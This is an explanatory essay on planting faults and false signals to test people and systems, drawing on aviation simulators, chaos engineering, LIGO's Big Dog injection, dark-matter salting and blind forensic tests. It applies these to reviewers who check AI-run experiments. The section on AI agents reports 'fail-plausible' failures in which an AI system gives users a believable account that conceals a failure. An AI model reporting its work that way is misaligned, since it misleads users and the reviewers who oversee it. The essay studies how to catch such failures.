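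There is much less evidence that simulators train people to notice faults. Most simulated failures are easy to notice, and the hardest part is responding to them. An engine failure swings the aircraft's nose to one side, a stall sets off an alarm, and a broken display goes black. A bug that inflates a test score sets off no alarm and may even produce the result everyone hoped for.

The faulty airspeed indicator in the Delft experiment came closer to such a bug. From take-off, its reading fell one knot further below the true speed every second. Pilots could discover the fault only by checking the reading against other information, such as the nose angle or ground speed. Among those who identified it, the varied group took 118 seconds on average and the predictable group 136, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But neither group had practised with instruments that drifted without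 warning, so we can't tell from this test whether such practice would help.

In another experiment, 40 airline pilots practised recovering from stalls. Half of them brought on the stall themselves and continued past the alarms before recovering, so they experienced how it developed. The other half started from a paused simulation and had to recover as soon as it resumed. The first group did better on a test of recognising the signs of a stall, but the difference was not quite statistically significant. They also felt more time pressure than the second group did when a stall later surprised them. These results are weak evidence that seeing a problem develop makes it easier to notice. A reviewer might learn more from watching a small data leak gradually raise a model's score than from reading a description of data leaks.

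### Can anyone surprise a crew in a simulator?

Pilots in a simulator expect something to fail, because that is usually why they are there. According to an interviewee in Inside Science, they can often guess what will fail, because training sessions tend to follow a pattern. They are probably more willing to report what they expect, like screeners taking a test with many bombs, so a pilot may report an engine failure in a simulator that she would hesitate to report on a real flight.

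Pilots are difficult to surprise in experiments. Chen and colleagues included more surprising scenarios than startling ones because they doubted they would surprise enough pilots. In the Delft test, even the group with predictable practice rated its surprise at only about 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, and nobody gave the highest rating. The pilots had agreed to take part in an experiment with malfunctions, whereas real emergencies arrive during routine flights and probably surprise crews more. Crews are therefore likely to perform better in a simulator than in the air.

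Surprise and variation only partly answer this objection. An instructor can vary the failures so that pilots don't know what will happen or when, and Landman and colleagues' stall experiment suggests that this alone makes a test more demanding. The instructor can also include sessions in which nothing goes wrong. But simulator time is expensive, and an airline is unlikely to pay for many uneventful hours just to make one failure unexpected.

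Simulated failures can be useful for training even when they are not a complete surprise. In the Delft experiment, varied practice helped although the pilots knew throughout that something would fail. Expecting trouble is a more serious problem when the aim is to measure how a crew would perform on an ordinary day, and varying a scheduled session cannot completely remove that expectation.

People who review AI-run experiments work mostly at a computer, where someone can plant a bug without needing a simulator or an aircraft. A group could therefore use scheduled exercises to teach unfamiliar kinds of bug, and hide a few others in routine reviews to measure how well people find them when they aren't expecting a test. Reviewers would know that planted bugs existed, much as screeners know about projected weapons, but they wouldn't know which reviews contained them.

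## Does chaos engineering test machines or people?

Chaos engineering mainly tests machines. Engineers deliberately cause failures in a running computer system, for example by switching off a server, to learn whether the system keeps working. Some companies also hold larger exercises, often called game days, that test whether staff can find the emergency plan, reach the right colleagues and log in to the systems they need. Anyone who plants bugs in research could use these companies' methods for limiting damage. It would be harder to copy how the companies detect trouble, because users soon complain about a broken video service but may never notice a wrong experimental result.

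### How Netflix breaks its own service

Netflix runs much of its service on rented servers in Amazon's data centres. A program called Chaos Monkey shut down some of these at random, only during working hours, when engineers could respond quickly. According to Basiri, Behnam and colleagues (2017), in *Chaos Engineering*, the purpose was to encourage engineers to design software that survives the loss of a server. They write that every Netflix engineer now does this routinely. If so, Chaos Monkey's main effect was on the engineers, who stopped assuming that a server would stay up.

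The article also sets out a general method, using Netflix's bookmarks service as an example. This service records where a viewer stopped watching. If it fails, viewers should still be able to play the video from the beginning.

The engineers start by choosing a measure that shows whether the system is working normally. Netflix counts how many videos start each second, because this number follows a regular daily pattern and falls if viewers can't watch. The engineers then predict that the number of starts will stay about the same when bookmarks fail. They test this on two small, randomly chosen groups of users. Every request to the bookmarks service fails for one group, and nothing changes for the other, the control group. If fewer videos start in the group without bookmarks, the engineers have found a weakness.

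*Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) describes the software that runs these experiments. In the paper's example, each group contains 1% of users. Netflix's ordinary monitoring data arrive about five minutes late, so the software separately counts successful and failed video starts every second and stops the experiment if the failure is hurting too many users. Experiments run only from 9 to 5 on weekdays, and together they may affect at most 5% of traffic in any of the three regions where Netflix has servers.

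If a small experiment goes well, engineers can widen it. In *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!*, Fossati, Di Penta and colleagues (2025) reviewed 50 blog posts and similar sources by practitioners. They found broad agreement that a team should start with simple failures and add complications gradually, perhaps one at a time.

Netflix's automated experiments revealed several wrongly set timeouts, which are limits on how long one service waits for another. The engineers noticed some problems even before the experiments ran, because designing them meant collecting the settings of many services on one screen, and some of the timeouts contradicted each other. A research group that works out where it could plant bugs may likewise find some that are already there.

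The experiments also missed some kinds of failure. One showed that the system coped well when a particular service returned errors. But Netflix had an incident in which all of that service's servers were missing from the directory that other services use to find them. The experiment had not covered this because the software could inject only one type of error at each point.

Totals can also hide a serious failure in a small group. If one user in 1,000 has a particular brand of television and a failure stops all of them from watching, the number of videos started falls by about 0.1%, which nobody would notice amid normal variation. Counting failed starts makes small groups easier to see, because failures are rarer than successes. But one faulty device that keeps trying can then set off a false alarm, so Netflix had to substantially raise the limit at which experiments stopped automatically.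 Its engineers also checked each apparent weakness by hand, because other teams would have lost confidence in the experiments if many reported problems had been false.

### Drills for staff

Amazon began holding game days in the early 2000s, designed by Jesse Robbins, who had trained as a firefighter. Staff usually learned some months ahead that a data centre would go down, but not which one or exactly when. The organisers then cut the power and let people respond as they would in a real emergency.

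Google's engineers founded a similar programme, Disaster Recovery Testing, in 2006, according to *Google DiRT*. Krishnan (2012) describes in *Weathering the Unexpected* an exercise that simulated an earthquake near Google's headquarters in California. The testers shut down a data centre that housed many internal systems and disconnected the headquarters offices. The disconnection defeated some teams' attempts to keep their services running on their own workstations. The outage also broke the login system in ways that few had expected, which locked most teams out of their workstations. Nobody could work, so the engineers all went to dinner at once and overwhelmed the cafés.

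Several of the failures involved people and procedures. Offices elsewhere had to take over urgent alerts, but redirecting the alerts required a system that the "earthquake" had knocked out. The software for approving business requests moved successfully to another site, but it was useless there because the only people who could approve requests or appoint other approvers were at headquarters. In a simulated power cut, staff at a data centre had to buy diesel but didn't know where to find the emergency spending procedure, and they found a colleague who offered to put the six-figure bill on his own credit card.

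Google also had a written plan for communicating in an emergency. In the first exercise, only one person found it and joined the right conference call. In the next drill, more than 100 people did, and Google discovered that the line could take only 40. On another call, someone put the line on hold and everyone heard the hold music, so the organisers learned that they needed a way to remove callers.

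Krishnan reports that Google fixed several of the problems from the earthquake before the next test. The increase from one person to more than 100 is a clear improvement, although staff who had just failed to find the plan may have expected to be tested on it again.

Unlike threat image projection, these drills don't produce a score for each person. Krishnan argues that an organisation should fix the error instead of reprimanding someone for the failure of a complex system. If only one person at Google can find the emergency plan, the obvious remedy is to move it somewhere easier to find.

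Chaos engineering drills may not test the hardest part of an engineer's job. John Allspaw, who ran technical operations at the online marketplace Etsy, wrote on his blog Kitchen Soap (2011) that these drills, known as game days, build confidence but don't really reproduce the mental load of a real failure, in which engineers must make sense of something unfamiliar. Similarly, pilots who rehearse familiar emergencies in a simulator don't practice making sense of an unfamiliar one.

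Google's drills take hundreds of staff several days, and have caused accidental outages and lost revenue. A technical team therefore reviews every test beforehand, each test needs a plan for reversing it, and a command centre monitors all the tests in progress. If a service is known to be unable to survive a test, the testers leave it running and record a failure, but no service can skip a test on the grounds that it would pass.

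During one drill, the testers shut down a building that turned out to contain Google's paging system. When they restored it, staff received thousands of delayed alerts and couldn't tell which were real and which belonged to the drill.

### Does it prevent outages?

The evidence that chaos experiments find weaknesses is fairly good, though most of it comes from the companies that run them. A wrongly set timeout or an unread emergency plan is a specific fault that engineers can inspect and fix. There is much less evidence about how many outages the experiments prevent.

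For example, Netflix's best-known success came in September 2015, when a failure at Amazon disrupted many services in one region for hours. An online handbook, *Chaos Engineering: Breaking Things on Purpose*, relays Netflix's claim that it avoided any significant impact because it had practised moving its traffic to other regions. This is plausible, since the drills rehearsed exactly the response the outage required. But it is the company's own account of one event, and nobody knows how well Netflix would have coped without the drills.

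Reviews of the field rely heavily on such accounts. Of the 50 sources that Fossati and colleagues reviewed, 32 came from the websites of companies that sell chaos engineering tools. By their classification, 47 discussed forming a hypothesis and 35 discussed limiting the impact of a test. Only 16 treated experiments on the live system as a central idea, although Netflix had made this one of its four principles. Several writers thought such experiments too risky and preferred to test a realistic copy. Just 10 sources discussed communication and cooperation between teams, which suggests that most practitioners think of chaos engineering as a test of machines.

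*Chaos Engineering: A Multi-Vocal Literature Review* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2024) examined 96 academic and practitioner sources from 2016 to April 2024. Proposals for new tools and techniques were the most common kind of academic work, and reports of practical experience were becoming somewhat more common outside academic journals. Most of the numerical measures the review lists, such as response time and error rate, compare a system during a staged failure with the same system in normal operation. These comparisons can show where the system is weak, but showing that chaos engineering prevents outages would require comparing similar services with and without it over a long period.

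Owotogbe and colleagues also found that fear of blame discourages companies from adopting chaos engineering, and that academic researchers had not studied this systematically. At Netflix, few teams used the software regularly when they had to set up their own experiments, so a central team began generating experiments for them. Similarly, few members of a research group may run bug-planting drills if they have to organise the drills themselves.

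### Faults for AI agents

Researchers have begun to apply the same methods to AI agents, which are AI systems that use databases and other software to carry out tasks. *Assessing and Enhancing the Robustness of LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Through Chaos Engineering* (2025) still described this application as largely unexplored. Since then, *ReliabilityBench* (2026) has used simulated failures to compare agents, and *MA-Mesh* (2026) has adapted Chaos Monkey to groups of agents by halting some mid-task and corrupting the messages that others receive.

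These experiments show how easily an error can pass through a system undetected. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) gave six AI models 24 multi-step tasks, such as booking travel, and made one tool fail during most runs. Sometimes the tool returned an explicit error, and at other times it returned a plausible but wrong answer, such as a number off by 20% to 60%.

| What the tool returned | Runs in which the agent treated the result as a problem |
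|---|---|
| An explicit error | 91.3% |
| A plausible wrong answer | 58.8% |
| No injected fault | 26.8% |

If we treat the last row as a false alarm rate, d' is about 2.0 for explicit errors and only 0.8 for plausible wrong answers. The tools sometimes produced real errors of their own, so some of those alarms may have been justified. Adding an instruction to check every result made no difference. The models, which included Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, were not among the strongest of 2026, and better ones might detect more errors.

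Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, interfered with messages between agents that were working together. Among the failed tasks with complete records, 20.7% gave no immediate sign of failure, rising to 76.2% when the fault had removed part of a message. How the agents were organised mattered much more than which model they used. Groups with a flat structure completed 53% of tasks despite the faults, compared with about 3% for groups arranged in a sequence or hierarchy. This was mainly because later agents in the flat groups could sometimes get the missing evidence by another route. A human reviewer who can open the original logs has a similar advantage over one who sees only the AI system's write-up.

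*When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) comes closer to the reviewer's task. It introduces a test in which a person or program has to diagnose an injected fault from the record of what the agents did. Some faults produce explicit errors, and others subtly change the content.

### What carries over to checking research

A written prediction is the easiest part of chaos engineering to copy. Before planting a data leak, a research group could write down what share of reviewers it expects to find the leak and which file it expects to reveal it. Otherwise the group will be tempted to decide afterwards that a bug everyone missed was unfairly hard. Fossati and colleagues conclude that teams should agree on their hypotheses before an experiment and not keep changing them.

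Chaos engineering's practice of limiting exposure is also worth copying. A group could start by planting a few bugs in experiments whose results nobody else is using yet. It could add more reviewers and more important experiments once it has shown that it can remove every planted bug.

A stop rule needs more adaptation. Netflix can wait for a drop in the number of videos started, because the harm shows up within seconds. When a reviewer misses a planted bug, the experiment looks finished, and a colleague may build on it. The person who keeps the sealed record of planted bugs therefore has to end the exercise at a fixed point, such as the close of the review.

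Computer systems also fail silently. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), which draws on eight weeks of incidents in a working AI-agent system, distinguishes two kinds of silent failure. In a "gray" failure, a service gets worse while its monitors show no problem. In a "fail-plausible" failure, the AI system gives the user a believable account that conceals the failure.

An AI-run experiment could easily contain such a failure. In an example from *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026), an agent queries a catalogue for the number of samples that meet two conditions. The catalogue's instructions give the wrong name for one condition, so the catalogue ignores it and counts every sample that meets the other. The number looks ordinary, so the agent carries on, and a reviewer who reads the final report will see nothing odd about it either.

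The remedy proposed there is to check properties that any correct answer must have. For instance, adding a condition to a search can never increase the number of matches. A researcher could similarly train a model on data with randomly shuffled labels and test it on separate data whose labels are also shuffled. If it does much better than chance, something is wrong. These checks reveal silent errors only if they break a rule someone thought to write down, and a bug that raises a model's score from 71% to 74% may not break any.

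## How do laboratories test themselves with false signals and samples?

Laboratories slip a false signal or sample into real work, keep a sealed record of it, and remove it before they publish. Gravitational-wave physicists and forensic laboratories do this to test their whole process, from the instrument or evidence bag to the final report. Dark-matter physicists do it mainly to stop themselves from adjusting an analysis until it gives the answer they hope for.

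### The Big Dog

LIGO is a pair of observatories in Washington State and Louisiana that look for gravitational waves, which are ripples in space. Virgo is a similar detector in Italy. Each uses lasers to measure tiny changes in the distance between mirrors several kilometres apart. In 2010 nobody had yet detected a gravitational wave directly.

In late 2009 the LIGO and Virgo collaborations agreed to let a small team fake a detection. Jonah Kanner and Alan Weinstein, two of the physicists the team fooled, tell the story in *The Astrophysicists Who Faked It*, published in Nautilus. About five people could inject signals, and even much of the top management didn't know what they were doing. They could add a few signals or none, and they left traces in data channels that everyone else had promised not to open.

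On 16 September 2010 the injectors moved the detectors' mirrors in the pattern that two merging stars would produce. Software detected the signal within minutes, and a text message woke Kanner at 2:40 a.m. He and eight colleagues discussed it for half an hour, then sent robotic telescopes to look for a flash in the same part of the sky. The signal seemed to come from the constellation Canis Major, so they called it the Big Dog.

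Next, the analysts had to work out how often noise alone would produce such a signal. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence* (Abadie, Abbott and colleagues, 2011) explains the method. A real wave reaches both LIGO sites within about a hundredth of a second, so if one site's data is shifted by several seconds, any match between the sites is a coincidence. The analysts shifted four months of data by every multiple of five seconds, which simulated 200,000 years of coincidences. Five were at least as strong as the Big Dog, or one every 40,000 years. But the analysts had searched six categories of event, and noise could have produced such a signal in any of them, so they put the rate at one in 7,000 years.

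The 7,000-year figure includes all five coincidences, each of which paired the Big Dog signal at one site with noise at the other. Counting them made the evidence look weaker than it was if the signal was real, but if the signal was a glitch, leaving them out would hide the fact that such glitches happen. Weinstein (2017), in *Searching for Gravitational Waves with LIGO*, calls such coincidences "little dogs" and knows of no right answer to the question of whether analysts should remove them.

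The collaborations spent six months checking the signal and writing a paper, and argued over whether to call it a "detection", a "discovery" or merely "evidence" in the title. According to LIGO, an independent committee reviewed the work, and on 14 March 2011 the collaborations' members voted unanimously that it was good enough to announce. About 300 of them were in the room in California, and another 100 joined by video. Jay Marx, the director of the LIGO Laboratory, then opened an envelope he had carried for months and told them the signal was fake.

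### What the exercise exposed

The scientists had found the signal but got some of its properties wrong. They thought it came from two black holes, while the injectors had meant to simulate a black hole and a neutron star in a different part of the sky. The injectors had caused the mismatch by using old software with an outdated model of the wave and a sign error at one detector. When the scientists allowed for both problems, they recovered the right values.

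An earlier exercise exposed a weakness in the search. According to *Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence in LIGO and Virgo* (2010), the injectors added a signal while the ground near the Louisiana site was shaking, and the search discarded it under a routine rule for data from such periods. The analysts had planned to check the discarded data for strong candidates, but they learned about the planted signal first, so they practised this step already knowing what they would find.

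One or two injections are too few to measure what share of real signals the collaborations would detect. LIGO estimates that share by using software to add many simulated signals to the data. The Big Dog injection mainly tested whether hundreds of scientists could agree on how much evidence was enough. Kanner and Weinstein write that before 2011 it wasn't clear that any amount of evidence would be enough.

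### When a real signal arrived

On 14 September 2015 the upgraded LIGO detectors picked up a real signal from two merging black holes. Many scientists assumed it was another fake. One recalls in LIGO's *New Territory* that he concluded the blind injection team had run a test without telling anyone. A member of the 2010 team said no such team existed when the signal arrived, but his colleagues still asked to see the secret channel, and found nothing in it. In *Following GW150914 Through the DARM Signal Chain*, Evans ruled out a hacker or a software bug by showing that 30 signals recorded inside the control system matched what the light sensors had picked up.

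Kanner and Weinstein credit the Big Dog drill with the calm that followed. The collaboration reused the drill's checklist and the framework of its detection committee. These are two insiders' recollections, and nobody knows how 2015 would have gone without the drill, but a ready-made checklist must have saved some time. Even after the drill, some researchers wanted to wait for a second signal before announcing the first.

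*Validating gravitational-wave detections* (Biwer, Barker and colleagues, 2016) reports that LIGO made no blind injections in the upgraded detectors' first run and had no plans for more. A likely reason is that real signals now gave the scientists practice. LIGO still moved its mirrors to test the equipment and analysis, but did so openly and marked the times in the data files.

### Salting the data

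Dark matter is invisible material that seems to make up most of the matter in the universe. LUX, an underground detector, monitored about 300 kg of xenon for flashes of light from hypothetical dark-matter particles called WIMPs.

A few flashes of light can decide the result of a search for dark matter. In *Results from a search for dark matter in the complete LUX exposure* (2016), the strongest limit on WIMPs, a hypothetical type of dark matter particle, corresponds to 4.2 expected events in 332 days of data. An analyst who sees three odd events and then thinks of a good reason to discard them could change the conclusion without meaning to cheat.

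To avoid biasing their analysis, physicists can hide all events that look like dark matter until the analysis is finished, but then they won't notice a detector fault that shows up only among those events. *Recommended conventions for reporting results from direct dark matter searches* (2021) describes an alternative called salting, in which someone mixes fake events into the data. The analysts can look at everything, but they don't know which events are fake, or how many there are, until they have settled the details of their analysis.

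*Sub-GeV Dark Matter Searches and Electric Field Studies* (2019) explains how LUX planted false signals. The team held back some of the measurements it had made while calibrating the detector with tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. It combined pulses of light from these measurements into events that imitated a WIMP, and inserted about 100 of them into the data. One person kept the list secret and revealed after the analysis which of the surviving events were fake.

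Analysts on another dark-matter experiment, CDMSlite, knew how the salting worked but not the numbers involved, according to *Search for Low-Mass Dark Matter with CDMSlite Using a Profile Likelihood Fit* (2018). The team replaced 393 real events with fake ones. The analysts' filters kept 105 of the fakes and 401 real events. The team had chosen the number of fakes so that those that survived would amount to one to three times the signal it expected to be able to rule out. An analyst who saw an excess therefore couldn't tell whether it was real.

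The salt at CDMSlite was there to hide the answer from the analysts, so the survival of only 105 of 393 salt events did not mean that anyone had failed. A baggage screener who caught the same share of projected weapons would be sent for more training. An analysis can be unbiased even if most of the salt is lost, but analysts who have learned to recognise the salt can be biased even if all of it survives.

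Salting stops protecting the analysis once someone reveals the fakes, and the LUX team developed two more filters after that point. The team tuned them only on calibration data, and they removed only events that clearly had not come from interactions in the liquid xenon. That seems reasonable, but readers have to trust that the team would have added the same filters if the remaining events had looked like a discovery.

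The pressure on analysts is unlikely to ease. LUX's successor, LZ, contains 10 tonnes of xenon and announced world-leading results in July 2022 and August 2024, according to *Construction and Science of SURF* (2026). Physicists are planning searches so sensitive that neutrinos from the Sun and the atmosphere will become a substantial background, which analysts will also have to distinguish from dark matter.

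People who review AI-run experiments can also want a particular answer. If a reviewer knows that any surprising number might be planted, she has a reason to investigate it even when she likes the result.

### Disguised samples in a crime laboratory

Forensic laboratories must regularly test their analysts, who nearly always know they are being tested. In September 2015, the Houston Forensic Science Center began hiding tests among its real cases. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the center's Quality Division, which is separate from the laboratory sections, makes a fake case look real.

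For a drink-driving case, the staff buy blood with a known alcohol concentration, remove the vendor's label and put the tubes in a standard police kit. They get a false name from a website, a Houston address from an online map and a case number from the police department's own system. For other kinds of evidence, they submit the request in the name of a real police officer who has agreed to this, and then warn the officer in case an analyst calls with a question.

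By the end of 2018, analysts had completed 901 planted cases. In 40 of these, they knew they were taking part in a special check. They recognised 51 of the other 861 (6%) as planted. These included 31 of 284 drug samples but only one of 107 fingerprint comparisons.

Small details gave the fakes away, as they do at airports. The handwriting on some forms was too neat for a police officer, so the staff began writing with their other hand. A crowbar had fingerprints where nobody would hold one. One examiner said a gun "smelled familiar" and correctly guessed that it was a test, although she had never examined it before.

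Her guess shows why the figure of 51 is hard to interpret. The count may include lucky guesses, and it leaves out anyone who suspected a fake but kept quiet. To encourage analysts to speak up, the laboratory gives them a Starbucks gift card for each fake they identify, but it charges them $1 for each real case they wrongly call a fake.

### What errors did the samples reveal?

Hundl and colleagues rate all 901 results satisfactory, but the programme found mistakes. One analyst extracted only parts of the text messages on a phone. In another case, a supervisor and an analyst both missed a ticked box for a fingerprint examination, and the drug analysis went ahead without it. The laboratory rewrote its instructions for phones and added a third check for the box.

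About three quarters of the completed cases were blood or drug samples, so the overall result is weak evidence about the other disciplines. For example, even if examiners made no errors in the 25 completed firearms cases, their true error rate could be as high as 11%.

Blood tests allow a finer check, because the laboratory reports a number. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in Blood Alcohol Analysis* covers 317 planted samples. The laboratory found no alcohol in any of the 89 samples that had none. For samples with a target of 0.08 g per 100 mL, the legal limit for drivers in Texas, it reported 0.073 to 0.078. Either the laboratory measured slightly low or the tubes contained slightly less alcohol than intended, and the planted samples can't show which.

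Firearms examiners compare marks on bullets and cartridge cases to judge whether they came from the same gun. In *Blind testing in firearms* (2022), Neuman, Hundl and colleagues analysed 51 planted cases, most of which involved many comparisons.

| Truth | "Same gun" | "Different guns" | "Inconclusive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same gun (386 comparisons) | 267 | 0 | 119 |
| Different guns (143 comparisons) | 0 | 37 | 106 |

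No examiner gave a wrong answer, but in 43% of these comparisons they gave no definite answer. That share was 74% when the bullets or cartridge cases came from different guns. Neuman and colleagues don't count "inconclusive" as an error, because some items are too damaged to judge and examiners should be able to say so. But under that rule, an examiner who always answered "inconclusive" would have a perfect record. Reviewers of experiments will sometimes want to answer "I can't tell" too, so whoever plants the bugs should decide beforehand how to score that answer.

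### Do people do better when they know it is a test?

Laboratories probably do better when they know they are being tested, but the direct evidence is old. Hundl and colleagues cite a national study from 1977 in which laboratories received both announced tests and disguised samples. They missed more and raised more false alarms on the disguised samples.

The Houston results can't confirm this, because the laboratory didn't give analysts the same items as both disguised and announced tests. It also deliberately made its disguised firearms cases harder than the usual announced tests, which seldom contain items that examiners would call inconclusive.

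Using unusually hard cases also limits what a court can learn from the programme. *Solving Daubert’s Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* argues that the programme's data will let the laboratory calculate error rates, which are needed to judge how much forensic evidence is worth. But results from unusually hard cases will not match those from ordinary casework, as Neuman and colleagues acknowledge for the share of inconclusive answers.

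### Keeping the secret and the record

These laboratories use different methods to keep staff from learning what is fake. LUX restricted access to its list of fake events. Since 2017, Houston's computer system has been able to hide which cases are planted from everyone outside the Quality Division. LIGO relied on trust, and Evans notes that any member willing to break the rules could have found the evidence.

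A sealed record also has to match what is in the data or sample. LIGO's injectors meant to add one signal and added another. In Houston, the Quality Division accidentally contaminated a cocaine sample with methamphetamine, and the analyst correctly reported both drugs. In both cases, scoring strictly by the record would have marked right answers as wrong. The Houston staff also mark some planted bullets with ink that shows only under ultraviolet light, but in 12 comparisons the mark was missing or had rubbed off, so nobody could establish the right answer.

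A planted item tests the process only from the point where it enters. LIGO's injectors moved the mirrors, so they tested the detectors, the software and the people. LUX added its salt while software was assembling the event files, which was too late to test the detector. Houston's samples start at the police property room and pass through the same storage as real evidence. That is how the laboratory discovered the overlooked tick box, which a test of the chemical analysis alone would have missed.

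Finally, laboratories have to keep planted items out of their real records. LIGO and Virgo deleted the data containing the Big Dog before Abadie and colleagues reported that they had found no gravitational waves. They later released those data separately, and the *blind_injection* page in GWOSC's public archive labels the signal as simulated. Houston tries to keep its planted fingerprints from spreading beyond a local database, where they are registered under false names. The prints belong to staff members, and the laboratory uses them only in cases of property and other non-violent crime, because its rules for more serious cases require sending prints to state and federal databases.

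## Does practice on planted errors leave a lasting skill?

People who encounter planted errors check more carefully for the next hour or two, but it is much less certain that they gain a skill that lasts for months. The longest trial with expert reviewers found a modest gain two or three months after training and a smaller, doubtful one after about six. Those reviewers learned from a course rather than from the planted errors.

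### Watching an automated aid fail

Some of the experiments most relevant to people who check an AI system's work used a simulated spacecraft. Engineering students in Berlin supervised its life-support system, which kept oxygen, pressure and other conditions within safe limits. When a valve leaked or a sensor broke, an automated aid normally raised an alarm, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. A student could check the diagnosis against tank levels and flow rates, but she had to click to see each reading, which disappeared after ten seconds, and she had other tasks to do. If the aid is nearly always right, it is tempting to stop checking.

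Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested whether students check a diagnostic aid more once they have seen it fail. The students first learned to diagnose faults by hand in a session of about four hours. On another day they trained with the aid, and the researchers warned them all that it could fail and told them to check it. For half of the students, the aid then overlooked two of the ten faults in training, and the researchers told them afterwards how well they had detected the faults themselves. For the other half, the aid worked perfectly.

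The test came straight after the training and lasted 100 minutes. The aid overlooked two faults and, at the end, misdiagnosed one.

| | Saw the aid overlook faults in training | Were only warned |
|---|---|---|
| Readings looked up per minute while all seemed well | 19.1 | 14.4 |
| Students who missed the first overlooked fault | 18% | 80% |
| Students who missed the second overlooked fault | 18% | 22% |
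| Relevant readings checked before accepting a diagnosis | about 60% | about 60% |
| Students who followed the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

The warning alone did little, since four fifths of the students who had only been warned missed the first fault that the aid overlooked. Each group had only about ten students, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but it is too large to attribute to chance. By the second overlooked fault, the two groups were about equal. The warned students apparently learned as much from one bad experience during the test as the others had from two in training. A reviewer who has already let a serious bug through may therefore gain less from a drill than one who hasn't. The advantage of a drill is that missing a fault in it does no harm.

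### Why one kind of failure may not help with another

Seeing the aid miss faults did not make students less likely to follow a wrong diagnosis. They seem to have judged its alarms and its diagnoses separately, so the misses lowered their trust in the alarms but not in the diagnoses.

Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with the opposite result. After the aid gave false diagnoses in training, people checked its diagnoses more thoroughly. But when the aid was silent, they looked for faults no more than people who had never seen it fail. The researchers conclude that training should include failures of every function that people rely on.

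The same problem appeared when the test came a week after training. Forty-five people trained for three and a half hours on a simulated process-control system. Its automatic repair facility was fully reliable for some, overlooked faults for others and misdiagnosed faults for the rest. In the test, those who had trained with the facility that overlooked faults were very likely to accept a wrong diagnosis. Training had also left the groups with different levels of trust in the automation, but those differences disappeared during the three-hour test. People's experience of a machine at work may therefore soon replace what they learned about it in training.

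A write-up of an AI-run experiment can mislead a reviewer by leaving out a problem or by explaining a result wrongly. For example, it might omit that training data leaked into the test set, or it might attribute a gain produced by the leak to a new method. A reviewer who practices only on omitted problems may learn to look for those and still believe the write-up's explanations.

### Does the caution wear off?

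Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, used the same spacecraft with 88 students. The aid gave half of them a wrong diagnosis at the very start of the session. It then gave 5 or 20 correct diagnoses in a row before another wrong one.

At the end, 2 of the 44 students who had met the early failure (4.5%) followed the wrong advice, compared with 9 of the 44 who hadn't (20.4%). The researchers' test gives a probability below 3% that such a difference would arise by chance, but an exact test, which suits small counts better, gives about 5%. The effect is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

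Among students who worked with the aid for two hours, those who had seen it fail early on looked up 97% of the readings they needed, compared with 92% for the others, and the gap stayed about the same throughout. Their trust in the aid fell sharply after the failure and then partly recovered, but they kept checking. This persistence is encouraging because a period of frequent targets in visual search helps for only a few dozen pictures, but the result covers only a single two-hour session.

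Checking more also doesn't always mean noticing more. Of the 11 students who followed the wrong advice, 5 had opened every reading that contradicted it, and 4 of those 5 seem to have looked at the numbers without taking them in. A research group that judges reviewers by which files they open would count such people as careful.

Another comparison suggests that something besides experience of failure matters a great deal. Among students who had not seen the aid give a wrong diagnosis before, about 20% followed one in this experiment, compared with 74% in the experiment with overlooked faults. That gap is more than three times as large as the effect of an early failure. The cause is uncertain because the experiments differed in several ways. For example, Reichenbach and colleagues admitted only students who had passed a test of diagnosing faults by hand. People may be more likely to check a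 machine's answer when they are confident they could work it out themselves. If so, planted bugs will do less for reviewers who have never run their own experiments, and those reviewers may need practice at doing the work as well as checking it.

Giving an automated aid less to do may not help either. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, compared an aid that only diagnosed faults with one that also recommended actions and one that carried them out if the student agreed. Students relied too heavily on all three aids.

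The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes in its abstract that neither training nor instructions can prevent people from relying too much on automated advice, and that both experts and novices do this. The Berlin results fit this conclusion if "prevent" means "eliminate". Seeing failures made students miss fewer faults, but some students still missed faults, and a warning alone left most students complacent.

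### Journal reviewers and planted flaws

The best long-term evidence about experts comes from the *BMJ*, a medical journal, which sent its reviewers papers with planted flaws. Their task was much closer to checking an experiment than watching a spacecraft is, because they read a complete study, looked for mistakes in its methods and spent an average of nearly two hours on each paper.

In *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) disguised three published trials and put nine major and five minor errors into each. About 600 reviewers agreed to take part. After everyone had been sent the first paper, one group attended a full-day workshop, another received materials to study at home, and a control group had no training. Both courses covered what editors want and how to appraise a randomised trial. Reviewers knew that the papers were part of a study,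 but not which errors to look for.

*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports that reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors, or 29%, in the first paper they reviewed. The table shows the results after training.

| Major errors found, out of nine | Home study | Workshop | No training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second paper, two to three months after training | 3.14 | 2.96 | 2.13 |
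| Third paper, about six months after training | 3.37 | 3.18 | 2.71 |

On the second paper, home study helped reviewers find an average of one extra major error (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.37), and the workshop helped them find 0.83 more (0.47 to 1.19). Despite this gain, the trained reviewers still missed about two thirds of the major errors. Most of them had expected the training to improve their reviews, so their expectations were a poor guide to how much it would help.

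On the third paper, the advantage shrank to 0.66 and 0.47 of an error and was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for reviewers' first scores and for multiple comparisons.

The gap between trained and untrained reviewers narrowed because the untrained reviewers improved more between the second and third papers. Trained reviewers also found slightly more errors on the third paper, so the table doesn't support the common interpretation that they forgot what they had learned. The third paper's errors may have been easier, or the untrained reviewers may have learned something from two earlier papers full of flaws. Weaker reviewers were also more likely to drop out. Because the trial used a different paper each time, it can't separate these explanations.

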